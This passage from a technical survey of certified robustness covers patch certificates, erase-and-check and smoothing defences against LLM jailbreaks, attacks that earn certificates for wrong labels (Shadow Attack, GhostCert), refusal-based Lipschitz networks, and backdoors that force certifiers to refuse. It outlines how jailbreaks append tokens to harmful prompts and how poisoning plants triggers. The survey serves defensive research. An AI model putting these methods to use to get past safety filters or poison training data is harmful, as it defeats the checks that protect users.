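MRCert therefore needs more masks. When a patch has changed the classifier's answer, MRCert searches for a first mask under which the label stays the same when any three more masks are added. If it finds one, it returns that label with a certificate. The first mask can remove the real patch, a second removes the hypothetical one, and the other two test whether the label is stable.

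The classifier must give a clean image the same label under every combination of four masks to guarantee that every patched version of the image will get a certificate. PatchCleanser would need the same condition to withstand two patches, just as a run-time certificate under additive noise needs a clean input with a certified radius of 2ε.

MRCert's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 81.3%. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it certifies and correctly labels 57.8% of clean images, but only 38.7% meet the stricter four-mask condition. For 32-pixel patches, the figures are 39.5% and 15.6%. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images. Among those whose patch fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them.

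### Erasing inserted text

Text allows a more complete reconstruction. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. In one common type, the adversary takes a harmful prompt P that the model would refuse and adds words, often nonsense, until the model complies. The clean input is P, and the received input is P with extra tokens, which are the words or parts of words that the model reads.

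If the adversary can only add tokens, the received prompt still contains all of P, in order. Erasing the right tokens restores P exactly, whereas masking a patch restores only part of an image. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in a procedure called erase-and-check. The defender chooses d, the largest number of added tokens the certificate should cover, and then proceeds as follows.

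1. Run a filter that labels text as harmful or safe on the received prompt.
2. Erase up to d tokens in every way that could undo the assumed attack, and run the filter on each shortened version.
3. Label the received prompt harmful if the filter flags any version, and safe otherwise.

Suppose the adversary adds l tokens, with l no larger than d. One of the versions has exactly those tokens removed, so the filter is run on P. If the filter flags P, the procedure flags the received prompt, whatever the adversary added. An evaluator can therefore measure the filter's detection rate on clean harmful prompts and use it as the certified detection rate under attack, without simulating an attack. For a filter with random output, the same argument applies to the probability of detection.

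The number of versions depends on where the adversary may insert tokens. In this example, the harmful prompt is "teach me cheque forgery", each word counts as one token, and the adversary adds "lantern" and "soon". The received prompt has six tokens, and d is 2. The last column gives the numbers for a received prompt of 30 tokens with d = 6. Both counts include the received prompt itself.

| Permitted insertion | Example of a received prompt | Versions, 6 tokens, d = 2 | Versions, 30 tokens, d = 6 |
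|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | teach me cheque forgery lantern soon | 3 | 7 |
| One block anywhere | teach me lantern soon cheque forgery | 12 | 166 |
| Scattered | teach lantern me cheque soon forgery | 22 | 768,212 |

For additions at the end, the three versions are the whole prompt, the prompt without "soon", and the prompt without "lantern soon", which is P. For a single block, the defender can erase any of six single tokens or any of five neighbouring pairs. For scattered insertions, there are 15 possible pairs instead of five. In each case the versions are all the possible originals, so P is among them, but the defender doesn't know which one it is.

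Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. Llama 2, a language model they instructed to judge whether a prompt was harmful, detected 92% of 520 clean harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller network they trained for the task, detected all 120 prompts in its test set. These are also the certified detection rates for all three types of insertion. By contrast, when DistilBERT checked only the received prompt, a standard search algorithm reduced its detection rate to zero by adding just 12 tokens.

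### False alarms and what the text certificate leaves out

A harmless prompt is now more likely to trigger an alarm, because it passes only if the filter accepts every version of it. If the filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, a harmless prompt with 166 versions would trigger a false alarm about 15% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since the versions share most of their words, but the risk still grows with the number of versions.

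With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, Llama 2 correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT passed 98%. When a single block could be erased from anywhere in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster as the block grew, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% with blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts. It also passed 99.2% with up to six scattered tokens erased, but checking each prompt took 28 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for up to two.

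These rates come from small samples. DistilBERT's 98.3% means two false alarms in 120 harmless prompts, which Kumar and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. It caught every harmful prompt in the test, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Prompts from other sources could be harder to classify.

Some false alarms are unavoidable even with a perfect filter. "How do I not poison my dog" is a harmless question, but erasing "not" makes it harmful. An adversary who starts from the harmful question and inserts "not" sends the same text, so a procedure that certifies detection of the harmful question must flag the harmless one too. (This example is a reconstruction.) The alarm is pointless here because inserting "not" removed the harmful request, but the certificate treats every insertion as an attack, even one that changes the meaning.

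The certificate also does not cover attacks that do more than add tokens. If the adversary rewords P, or replaces or deletes a word, P may not be among the versions the filter checks. The filter might still flag a paraphrase, but this is not guaranteed. Adding more than d tokens can also keep P out of those versions. The guarantee applies only to harmful prompts that the filter recognises when they are clean. Llama 2 missed 8% of clean harmful prompts, so an adversary could use one of those unchanged.

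Kumar and colleagues also offer faster variants without the certificate. One variant, for attacks that add text at the end of a prompt, checks a random 30% of the versions. It detected more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but it may skip the version that is the clean prompt.

### Certified defences for language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer defences try to cover replaced text as well as added text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the input into a structural prompt, which the adversary cannot change, and a payload, in which the adversary may change a limited number of tokens. The defence repeatedly removes random parts of the payload and combines the model's responses.

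Such certificates generally work by making clean copies common. Suppose, for illustration, that the payload has 100 tokens, the adversary has replaced five, and each copy keeps ten tokens at random. About 58% of the copies then contain none of the adversary's tokens. If the model would refuse every such copy of the clean prompt, it will refuse at least 58% of the copies of the attacked one, so a majority vote still gives a refusal. But ten tokens out of a hundred may not reveal what the user wants, so Cheng and colleagues train the model to work with incomplete text.

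On Llama 3, the reported success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks and is not the certified bound. The certificate applies only if the structural prompt stays clean and the number of changed payload tokens stays within the limit, so it does not cover a paraphrase that replaces most of the words.

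SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and aggregates the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, and does not require any part of the prompt to stay clean. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of real attacks declines exponentially with the number of changes rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper replaces it with a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, where ε is now a small probability and not a perturbation budget.

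This makes the bound more realistic, but the defender has to estimate ε from known attacks. An adversary who designs a jailbreak that still works after random typing errors can violate the assumption without exceeding any limit on length or number of changes. Erase-and-check doesn't rely on this assumption, since its proof holds for every string of up to d added tokens.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a repair step, much as denoised smoothing does for images. The defence disrupts each copy of the prompt, then rectifies it so that the model receives text more like its training data. The paper derives a tight bound on the probability that a smoothing defence succeeds, and sets out how strong the disruption must be. It reports success against both token-level and prompt-level attacks. A prompt-level attack can reword the whole request, in which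 case erasing tokens would not recover the original.

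## Attacked inputs that receive certificates

Every certificate covered so far assumes a limit on what the adversary may do, such as a perturbation size, a range of angles or a number of added words. The defender usually cannot tell from the received input x' whether the adversary kept to that limit. If the adversary exceeded it, the defender may get a valid certificate for an altered input that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers have deliberately produced such inputs.

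### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, tried to alter images so that they would still look natural but receive the wrong label and a certificate with a large radius. Ordinary attacks keep the perturbation small, which tends to leave the image near a decision boundary, where certified radii are small. Their Shadow Attack sets no limit on the perturbation's norm and instead penalises noticeable changes, namely abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in average colour, and changes that affect red, green and blue unequally. The resulting perturbation mostly lightens or darkens the picture smoothly. Since the smoothing radius depends on the vote share, the attack searches for a perturbation that makes the noisy copies agree on one wrong label.

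They tested the attack on smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It found an adversarial example for every validation image on which the classifier did not abstain. A stricter version, which changes all three colour channels equally, succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the average certified radii of natural and attacked images.

| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
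|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii at every noise level. On ImageNet, they had much smaller radii at the two higher levels, although the paper's text describes the attacked radii as larger on average. The ImageNet attack was also less thorough. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes because trying all of them would have taken too much computation, and a fuller search might have found larger radii.

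Even a CIFAR-10 classifier that Salman and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples gave attacked images a larger mean certified radius than natural ones, 0.65 compared with 0.60 at σ = 0.5.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a bound-propagation method that issues certificates without sampling. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the smaller networks gave a correct label with a certificate to an average of 27.9% of natural images, and a wrong label with a certificate to 33.1% of attacked images. For the larger networks, these figures were 28.8% and 32.7%.

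### Why this breaks no theorem

In a successful Shadow Attack, the clean image x lies outside the certified ball around x', so the certificate does not cover x. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate is technically correct.

Certificates imply a minimum size for such an attack (this step is a reconstruction). If the classifier f gives x and x' different classes, their certified balls cannot overlap, because f would have to give both classes to any shared point. The distance between x and x' is therefore at least the sum of the two radii. In the paper's opening example, an ImageNet picture has a certified radius of 0.13 before the attack and 0.24 after it, so the perturbation's ℓ2 length must be at least 0.37.

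### Ghost certificates

The Shadow Attack's perturbations are usually far larger than this minimum. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) asked whether smaller ones would be enough. Their attack, GhostCert, alters only the regions that most affect the classifier's output and follows the outlines of objects.

In one example, the clean image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack gave it a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.14, using a perturbation of ℓ2 length 13.28. GhostCert reached a radius of 1.23 with a perturbation of length 4. Even this smaller perturbation was more than twice the minimum length of 1.63, which is the sum of the clean and attacked radii.

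With 1,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius a defence can certify is 1.23. If the defence used those settings to certify this radius, it must have given every copy the same wrong label. The perturbation that caused the error can still be faint. If it has length 4 and is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each colour value by less than 3 of the 255 steps.

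Vo and colleagues tested GhostCert on ImageNet against a smoothed ResNet-50, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, the diffusion-based defence of Xiao and colleagues. For each model and noise level, they used 100 images that the model had classified correctly and certified. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly all images, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%.

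DensePure was the hardest to attack, but at σ = 0.25 GhostCert still succeeded on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the size of the perturbation. These rates count every wrong label, however small its radius. GhostCert's average radii against DensePure were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. Against the ensemble at σ = 1.0, no attack produced an average radius as large as that of the clean images.

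The evidence that people would not notice the changes is weaker. In a user study, participants saw pairs of attacked images and chose the more natural one. They picked GhostCert's image over the Shadow Attack's 58% to 74% of the time. The study did not compare either image with the clean original, so it does not show how often people would notice the changes. Like Ghiasi and colleagues, Vo and colleagues say that their attack does not invalidate any certificate.

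### A certificate without a budget

Attacked inputs can also receive certificates. Cullen and colleagues therefore argue in their position paper that a certified radius bounds only the distance to the nearest input that gets a different class, not the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That nearest input may be an adversarial example if x' is clean and correctly labelled, but it may be a clean input if x' is itself an adversarial example.

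Their Theorem 1 states that a certificate of size ε at an input may be for a correct or an incorrect class. A certificate therefore does not by itself show whether anybody has attacked the input. They support this with the constant classifier described earlier, which certifies every input but, with ten equally common classes, would label only one in ten correctly.

The example proves that a certificate does not imply a correct label. It illustrates a successful attack less well, because no attack can change this classifier's answer. The certificates are therefore correct, even though the classifier is nearly useless. The Shadow Attack is a better illustration because the adversary does change the answer, and the new answer has a certificate.

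### What the budget adds

Suppose a defender receives an image that the classifier labels "gibbon" with a certified radius of 0.6. At least five histories fit what the defender sees:

| What happened | Size of the change | Class of the clean image according to f | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gibbon arrived unaltered | 0 | gibbon | gibbon |
| Somebody altered a gibbon slightly | 0.3 | gibbon | gibbon |
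| A panda that f mislabels arrived unaltered | 0 | gibbon | panda |
| Somebody slightly altered a panda that f mislabels | 0.3 | gibbon | panda |
| Somebody heavily altered a panda that f labels correctly | 4 | panda | panda |

Without a limit on the adversary, the defender cannot rule out any of the five rows. If the defender knows that no perturbation exceeds 0.5, they can rule out only the last row.

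If the adversary's budget is no larger than the certified radius, then f(x') = f(x), as with any run-time certificate under additive noise. The defender still does not know whether x' is clean, but the adversary has not changed the answer, and any error f makes on x' is one it also makes on x. Cullen and colleagues concede that the predicted class stays constant if the adversary is known to be ε-bounded in the certified norm.

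Mangal, Leino and colleagues had already stated the conditional result as a theorem in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They prove that if a model answers only when it can certify the input at radius ε, any input it answers "is not an adversarial example". This is compatible with Theorem 1, although it sounds like the opposite, because they assume a norm-bounded adversary and count x' as adversarial only if f gives it a different class from the original. The slightly altered panda that f already mislabelled is therefore not an adversarial example in their sense, even though someone tampered with it.

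The budget must also use the same norm as the certificate. Cullen and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that, for an image with d colour values, an ℓ2 radius of r covers every ℓ∞ change of up to r/√d. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers all changes of up to about 2.3 steps per colour value, whereas the usual ℓ∞ adversary may change each value by up to 8 steps.

Justifying the budget is harder. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers originally limited perturbations to a small ball to keep them imperceptible to people. But an adversary who only wants to avoid notice can apparently make changes several times larger than the certified radii. A defender who relies on a budget of 0.5 therefore needs a better reason than the visibility of larger changes, such as a physical limit on how much the adversary can alter the signal.

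### How often a certified answer may be wrong

Theorem 1 shows that a certificate does not prove a label correct, but it could still be statistical evidence for the label. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. A certificate on a clean input from a familiar source is therefore a reason to be somewhat more confident in the label.

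The size of the difference depends on the data and the classifier. In the ImageNet measurements by Zargarbashi and colleagues, about one in five certificates on clean images was for the wrong class.

A rough reconstruction shows that an adversary can make that proportion worse without exceeding the budget. The ImageNet classifier of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter with σ = 0.5 labels 57% of clean images correctly. For 37% of all images, it is correct with a certified radius of at least 1.0. If the budget is 0.5, those images keep a radius of at least 0.5 under every permitted attack.

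The adversary may be able to move the other 20% close enough to a boundary that they lose their certificates. The classifier gets the remaining 43% wrong or declines to label them. In the worst case, the adversary could move all of those images to points where a wrong answer has a certificate, and 43 of every 80 certified answers would then be wrong.

Real attacks are unlikely to approach this extreme, because many mislabelled images probably have no such point within reach. The calculation only shows how little the theorem guarantees about the mix of correct and wrong answers among those certified. The budget prevents the adversary from turning a correct answer into a certified wrong one, but the adversary can still remove certificates from correct answers.

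It is even less certain that a large radius is evidence of a clean input. Cullen and colleagues allow that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because they often lie near decision boundaries, but they call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. The Shadow Attack results support their caution. A rule that treats large radii as a sign of clean inputs would have helped somewhat on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, but on CIFAR-10 the attacked inputs tended to have larger radii. An adversary who knows the rule can also aim for a large radius.

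### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Publishing certificates may also help an adversary. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack that uses them to find smaller perturbations. A certificate on a correctly labelled input identifies a region that the attacker need not search. Once the attacker has found a misclassified input, that input's certificate shows how far the attacker can move it back towards the original while keeping the wrong label.

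On smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, this attack found the smallest perturbation of any method tested for 87% of images at σ = 0.5 and 92% at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.5, its median perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, the next best method. At σ = 1.0, the medians were 1.26 and 1.46.

The improvement looks much larger on ImageNet, where the median perturbation size at σ = 0.5 was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for projected gradient descent. But these medians cover only successful attacks, and the new attack succeeded on 63% of the images, compared with 82% for projected gradient descent. Part of the difference may come from the new attack succeeding mainly on easier images. Comparing each perturbation with the image's certified radius partly corrects for this. The new attack's perturbations were 127% larger than the radius, and those from projected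 gradient descent were 211% larger.

Cullen and colleagues stress that their attacks do not invalidate the certificate of any individual input either. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were typically 56% larger than the certified radius of the clean image. A defender who claimed robustness only up to the certified radius is still correct.

They recommend releasing only the predicted class and keeping the certificates and vote shares confidential, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius. They accept that a determined attacker could still build a substitute model and certify that instead.

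This advice helps only against an adversary with limited access. Under the usual threat model, the adversary knows the network's parameters and σ and can compute a certificate for any input, so publishing certificates reveals nothing new to the adversary. Secrecy is more useful for a commercial service whose users can submit images but cannot inspect the model, though those users lose the information the certificate was supposed to give them.

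### The warning about false confidence

In the position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Someone who deploys a model they believe is certifiably safe may see no need for other protection, even against rotations and other changes that an ℓp certificate is unlikely to cover. Cullen and colleagues compare this to differential privacy, where a formal guarantee can become advertising material.

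They also claim that the only reliable, actionable information from a certification method is that an input has no certificate. But if the adversary stayed within the assumed budget, a large enough certified radius proves that the attack did not change the answer. The absence of a certificate is also less reliable than they claim, because clean inputs near a decision boundary have small radii and an incomplete method may fail to certify a stable input.

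One of the two alternative views considered in the position paper is that any improvement from certification makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. Cullen and colleagues agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to create an illusion of protection, which could make developers complacent and divert effort from other defences.

The other view is that certification researchers write for technical readers and are not responsible for what the public expects. The paper replies that technical users also need to understand the limits, and that people without a technical background may overestimate a certificate if nobody explains its scope. Both replies are predictions about how people will behave. The paper cites studies of how users understand privacy guarantees but no studies of people who use certified classifiers, and it calls for research on how the presentation of certificates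 affects expectations.

No one seems to have published a reply to the position paper. Mangal and colleagues make the fullest case for the other side, though they wrote two years earlier. They accept that real adversaries do not stay within a small ball and that certified defences have seen little practical use, but they defend robustness within the ball as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters.

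They also state the assumptions behind their proof that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. One is that no permitted perturbation changes an input's true class. This is reasonable for faint noise, but a large enough change can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, which makes the original label wrong.

Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can define "looks the same to a person" formally enough to prove anything about it. This is an obstacle to the obvious remedy for the Shadow Attack and GhostCert, which is to certify against every change that leaves an image looking the same. A second neural network could judge whether two images look alike, but an adversary could fool it and the classifier together, and a certificate that relied on the second network would then be unsound.

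## Refusing inputs that cannot be certified

Under the standard rule for run-time certificates, the defender answers only when the received input x' has a certified radius of at least the budget ε, and refuses otherwise. The drawback is that the defender also refuses some clean inputs because they lie too close to a decision boundary, and an adversary can push others there.

### Why the clean input needs a radius of 2ε

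If the output is constant within 2ε of the clean input x, then by the triangle inequality it is also constant within ε of every x' the adversary can send, and the converse is true.

Suppose every permitted x' has a certificate of radius ε. Take any point z within 2ε of x, and let m be the midpoint of x and z. The adversary may send m, and the certificate at m covers both x and z, so f(z) = f(x). The output must therefore be constant on the whole ball of radius 2ε around x. (This argument and the worked numbers below are reconstructions.)

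For randomized smoothing, a computed radius of 2ε at x is also sufficient. With two classes, the radius is R(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p_A(x)), and the bound of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on the vote share after a move δ rearranges to

R(x + δ) ≥ R(x) − ‖δ‖.

The same inequality holds for the move back, so R never changes by more than the distance moved. A function with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest change in its output per unit change in its input. The smoothed score σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is 1-Lipschitz for every base classifier, even an erratic one.

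The table works this out for σ = 0.5 and a budget of 0.5.

| Vote share at x | Radius at x | Guaranteed radius after the attack | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.66 | verify the answer on every x' |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.14 | verify the answer on x, but perhaps not on x' |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | none | refuse, even if x arrives unaltered |

In the second row, the classifier gives x' the same class as x, but the defender may have to discard that answer. In the third row, the adversary may be able to change the class. Certified balls of different classes cannot overlap, so the new answer would have a radius of at most 0.08, and the defender would refuse it.

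The thresholds are vote shares of 84.1%, which gives a radius R of 0.5, and 97.7%, which gives an R of 1.0. A defender who knows only the vote shares cannot lower either threshold, because an adversary can reduce R by the full length of the perturbation when the classifier is the flat-boundary one from Cohen and colleagues' proof.

Sampling error makes refusals more common, because the inequality uses true vote shares and the defender can only estimate them. In the first row, the true share after the worst attack is 90.8%. At 99.9% confidence, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires about 877 votes out of 1,000, so a defender who samples 1,000 copies will nearly always get the certificate. With 100 copies, the defender needs 95 votes and would refuse about nine times in ten.

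A defender can retry with less noise before refusing an input. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, start with the noisiest of several smoothed classifiers and accept its answer only if the vote share exceeds a threshold. Otherwise they move to the next lower noise level, and they abstain if no level passes the threshold. Their certificate accounts for the choice of level by covering only perturbations too small to make any noisier classifier confident in a different class.

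For one classifier, this cascade and a fine-tuned denoiser together raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%. The gain at large radii is small because an answer from a low noise level usually has a small certified radius. A defender who requires a radius of ε may still have to refuse such an answer.

### Globally robust networks

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built refusal into the network. They call a classifier ε-globally-robust if any two inputs at most ε apart either get the same class or include at least one that the classifier refuses. Regions with different classes must therefore have a strip of refused inputs at least ε wide between them. A classifier that refuses everything also meets the definition, so an evaluation must measure accuracy as well.

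Their network, called a GloRo Net, has one output more than there are classes. Let y_i be the score of class i, let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that score, and let j be the class with the highest score. The extra output is

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε),

and the network refuses unless y_j is larger. Within a distance ε of the input, y_j can fall by at most K_jε and a rival y_i can rise by at most K_iε. If y_j exceeds y_⊥, no rival can catch up anywhere in that ball, so the network's answer is locally robust there.

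For example, suppose that ε is 0.5, every K_i is 1, and the scores are 3.0 for "panda", 1.8 for "gibbon" and 0.5 for "lemur". The extra output is 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8, so the network answers "panda". At worst, an adversary within the budget can lower the panda score to 2.5 and raise the gibbon score to 2.3. "Panda" still scores higher than "gibbon", but the extra output is now 3.3, so the network refuses. The clean input had a certified radius of 0.6, which is between ε and 2ε. The derivation for smoothing also applies here because a radius computed from score gaps and a fixed Lipschitz bound is also 1-Lipschitz.

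Leino and colleagues prove that using ε/2 in the formula is enough for global robustness at ε. If the network answers two inputs at most ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both. The midpoint must then have the same class as each input, so the two inputs have the same class. Tramèr found the same factor of two for detectors. The smaller threshold leads to fewer refusals but a weaker guarantee for a defender who has only x'.

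The difference shows up in one dimension. Let the underlying classifier answer "light" above 0 and "dark" below it, with a budget of 0.5. With the smaller threshold, the network refuses inputs between −0.25 and 0.25. If the clean input is 0.2 and the adversary sends −0.3, the network answers "dark", although the underlying classifier would have called the original "light". Global robustness permits this because the network would have refused 0.2. With the full threshold of 0.5, it refuses −0.3 as well. (The example is a reconstruction.)

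The bounds K_i come from multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. The bounds are fixed after training, so the defender computes them only once. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing. The certificates are also deterministic, whereas smoothing is usually run with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

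On an ordinary network, this kind of Lipschitz bound is far too large to certify anything useful. GloRo training counts a refusal on any training image as an error, which pushes the network towards small Lipschitz constants. The bound is still somewhat loose after this training. On CIFAR-10 it was 15.8, while the steepest change a search found was 11.0. If 11.0 were the true constant, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to about 64%, so some refusals may come from the loose bound rather than from instability in the network.

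### What current Lipschitz networks can answer

Later designs have improved considerably. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of these designs and notes that they still produce a certificate in a single run of the network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks whose layers preserve distances almost exactly, which keeps the Lipschitz bound tight, and compared them with BRONet, a 2025 network.

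The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The last two columns show certified accuracy at ε and at 2ε, where ε is an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14).

| Network | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | no | 77.0 | 58.4 | – |
| BRONet (2025) | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
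| BRONet (2025) | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 |

In the third row, the network labels 85.0% of clean images correctly, but a defender who demands a certificate gives a correct answer on only 73.2%, even with no adversary present. Under attack, the underlying network would still label those 73.2% correctly, but the defender is guaranteed to be able to verify only 58.8%. Not knowing x therefore loses the defender up to 14.4 percentage points, in addition to the 11.8 lost by refusing clean images.

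A defender who refuses uncertified inputs should therefore compare networks at 2ε, which can change their ranking. A smaller LipNeXt model's certified accuracy is two points below the larger one's at 36/255 (71.2%) but slightly above it at 72/255 (59.2%). AOL, an older network, does worse than both at these radii and has a clean accuracy of only 71.6%. But at 108/255 its certified accuracy is 49.0%, compared with 43.3% for the larger LipNeXt, so it would be the safer choice for a budget of 54/255.

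Designers can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy within one architecture. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), a version tuned for robustness has 74% clean accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy, while a version tuned for accuracy reaches 91.5% clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, Lipschitz networks still have much lower certified accuracy than smoothing at large radii. The best LipNeXt model, with two billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1.0, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Smoothing with the diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3%. For a budget of 0.5, each defender could be sure of a correct, verified answer on roughly those shares of images.

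### Adding refusal to an existing classifier

Both kinds of defence require either many noisy copies or a specially built network. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, try to avoid both by refusing inputs with a small margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. They prove that if an ℓ2 adversary changes the class within the budget, the margins q satisfy

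q(x') ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x),

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The defender does not know q(x), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the test cannot be applied directly. However, a margin is never negative, so a defender can drop q(x) and refuse whenever q(x') ≤ √2·L·ε (this step is a reconstruction). That is essentially the GloRo rule. Knowing the clean margin would only let the defender refuse less often.

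L is harder to obtain, since no useful bound is available for most pretrained networks. Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value by perturbing x' and measuring how the margin changes. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors refused every successful attack tested, and between 62% and 82% of those attacks met the conditions of the proof. But checking those conditions requires the clean input as well as the attacked one. An evaluator with both can check them, but a defender who has only the input received cannot, and so has no proof for the inputs the detector accepts.

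The share of clean inputs refused varies widely. At a budget of 0.1, a vision transformer with one detector refused 3.6% of clean images while catching every tested attack. At a budget of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 network with another detector refused 93.6%. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%, which would still be too many for most uses.

### Forcing a system to refuse

A system that refuses inputs needs a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a simpler program. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that an adversary can cause these refusals. The classifier never gives a wrong answer, but the fallback has to handle the inputs that the classifier refuses.

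If the fallback is a weaker classifier, accuracy falls in proportion to the share of inputs refused. If it is slower, the average time per input is t_model + a·t_fallback, where a is the refusal rate. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. If the model takes 1 unit of time and a human reviewer takes 1,000, raising the refusal rate from 5% to 95% raises the average time from 51 to 951 units, and a review team sized for the lower rate would soon have a backlog.

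An adversary who stays within ε can already force refusals on clean inputs with a radius between ε and 2ε. Lorenz and colleagues study a stronger adversary who interferes with training and plants a backdoor. The network behaves normally unless an input contains a secret trigger, in which case the certifier fails to certify it. In their experiments, the trigger is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the top left corner.

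They plant the backdoor in two ways. In the direct attack, the adversary trains the network, perhaps as a supplier, and adds a term to the training loss that makes certification fail on triggered images. In the indirect attack, the adversary only adds images to the victim's training data, increasing its size by 1%. These images carry the trigger and have random labels, so the network cannot learn a consistent answer for them. Its class scores therefore stay close together, and the certifier finds no safe margin.

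The table shows the percentage of triggered images with a certificate, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs. Budgets are measured in ℓ∞ on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Dataset and training method | Budget | Attack | Certified without backdoor | Certified with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, certified training | 0.02 | indirect | 97.2 | 33.8 |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.02 | indirect | 92.3 | 15.7 |
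| Digits, certified training | 0.05 | direct | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Signs, certified training | 0.005 | indirect | 83.0 | 40.8 |
| Signs, adversarial training | 0.005 | indirect | 63.1 | 17.5 |

Accuracy and certification rates on images without the trigger fell by at most eight points, so the victim would probably notice nothing in testing. In the direct attack shown here, the network still labelled 98.6% of triggered digits correctly but could no longer certify any of them.

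The largest drop from poisoning in the paper's main tables is 77 points. The abstract attributes a drop of up to 95 points to poisoning 1% of the data, but in the results that figure comes from the direct attack. A 77-point drop is still severe, but these experiments used small networks. On a larger traffic-sign network, the certifier failed on every clean image at a budget of 0.01 even without the backdoor. At 0.005, the backdoor lowered the certified share from 20% to 10%.

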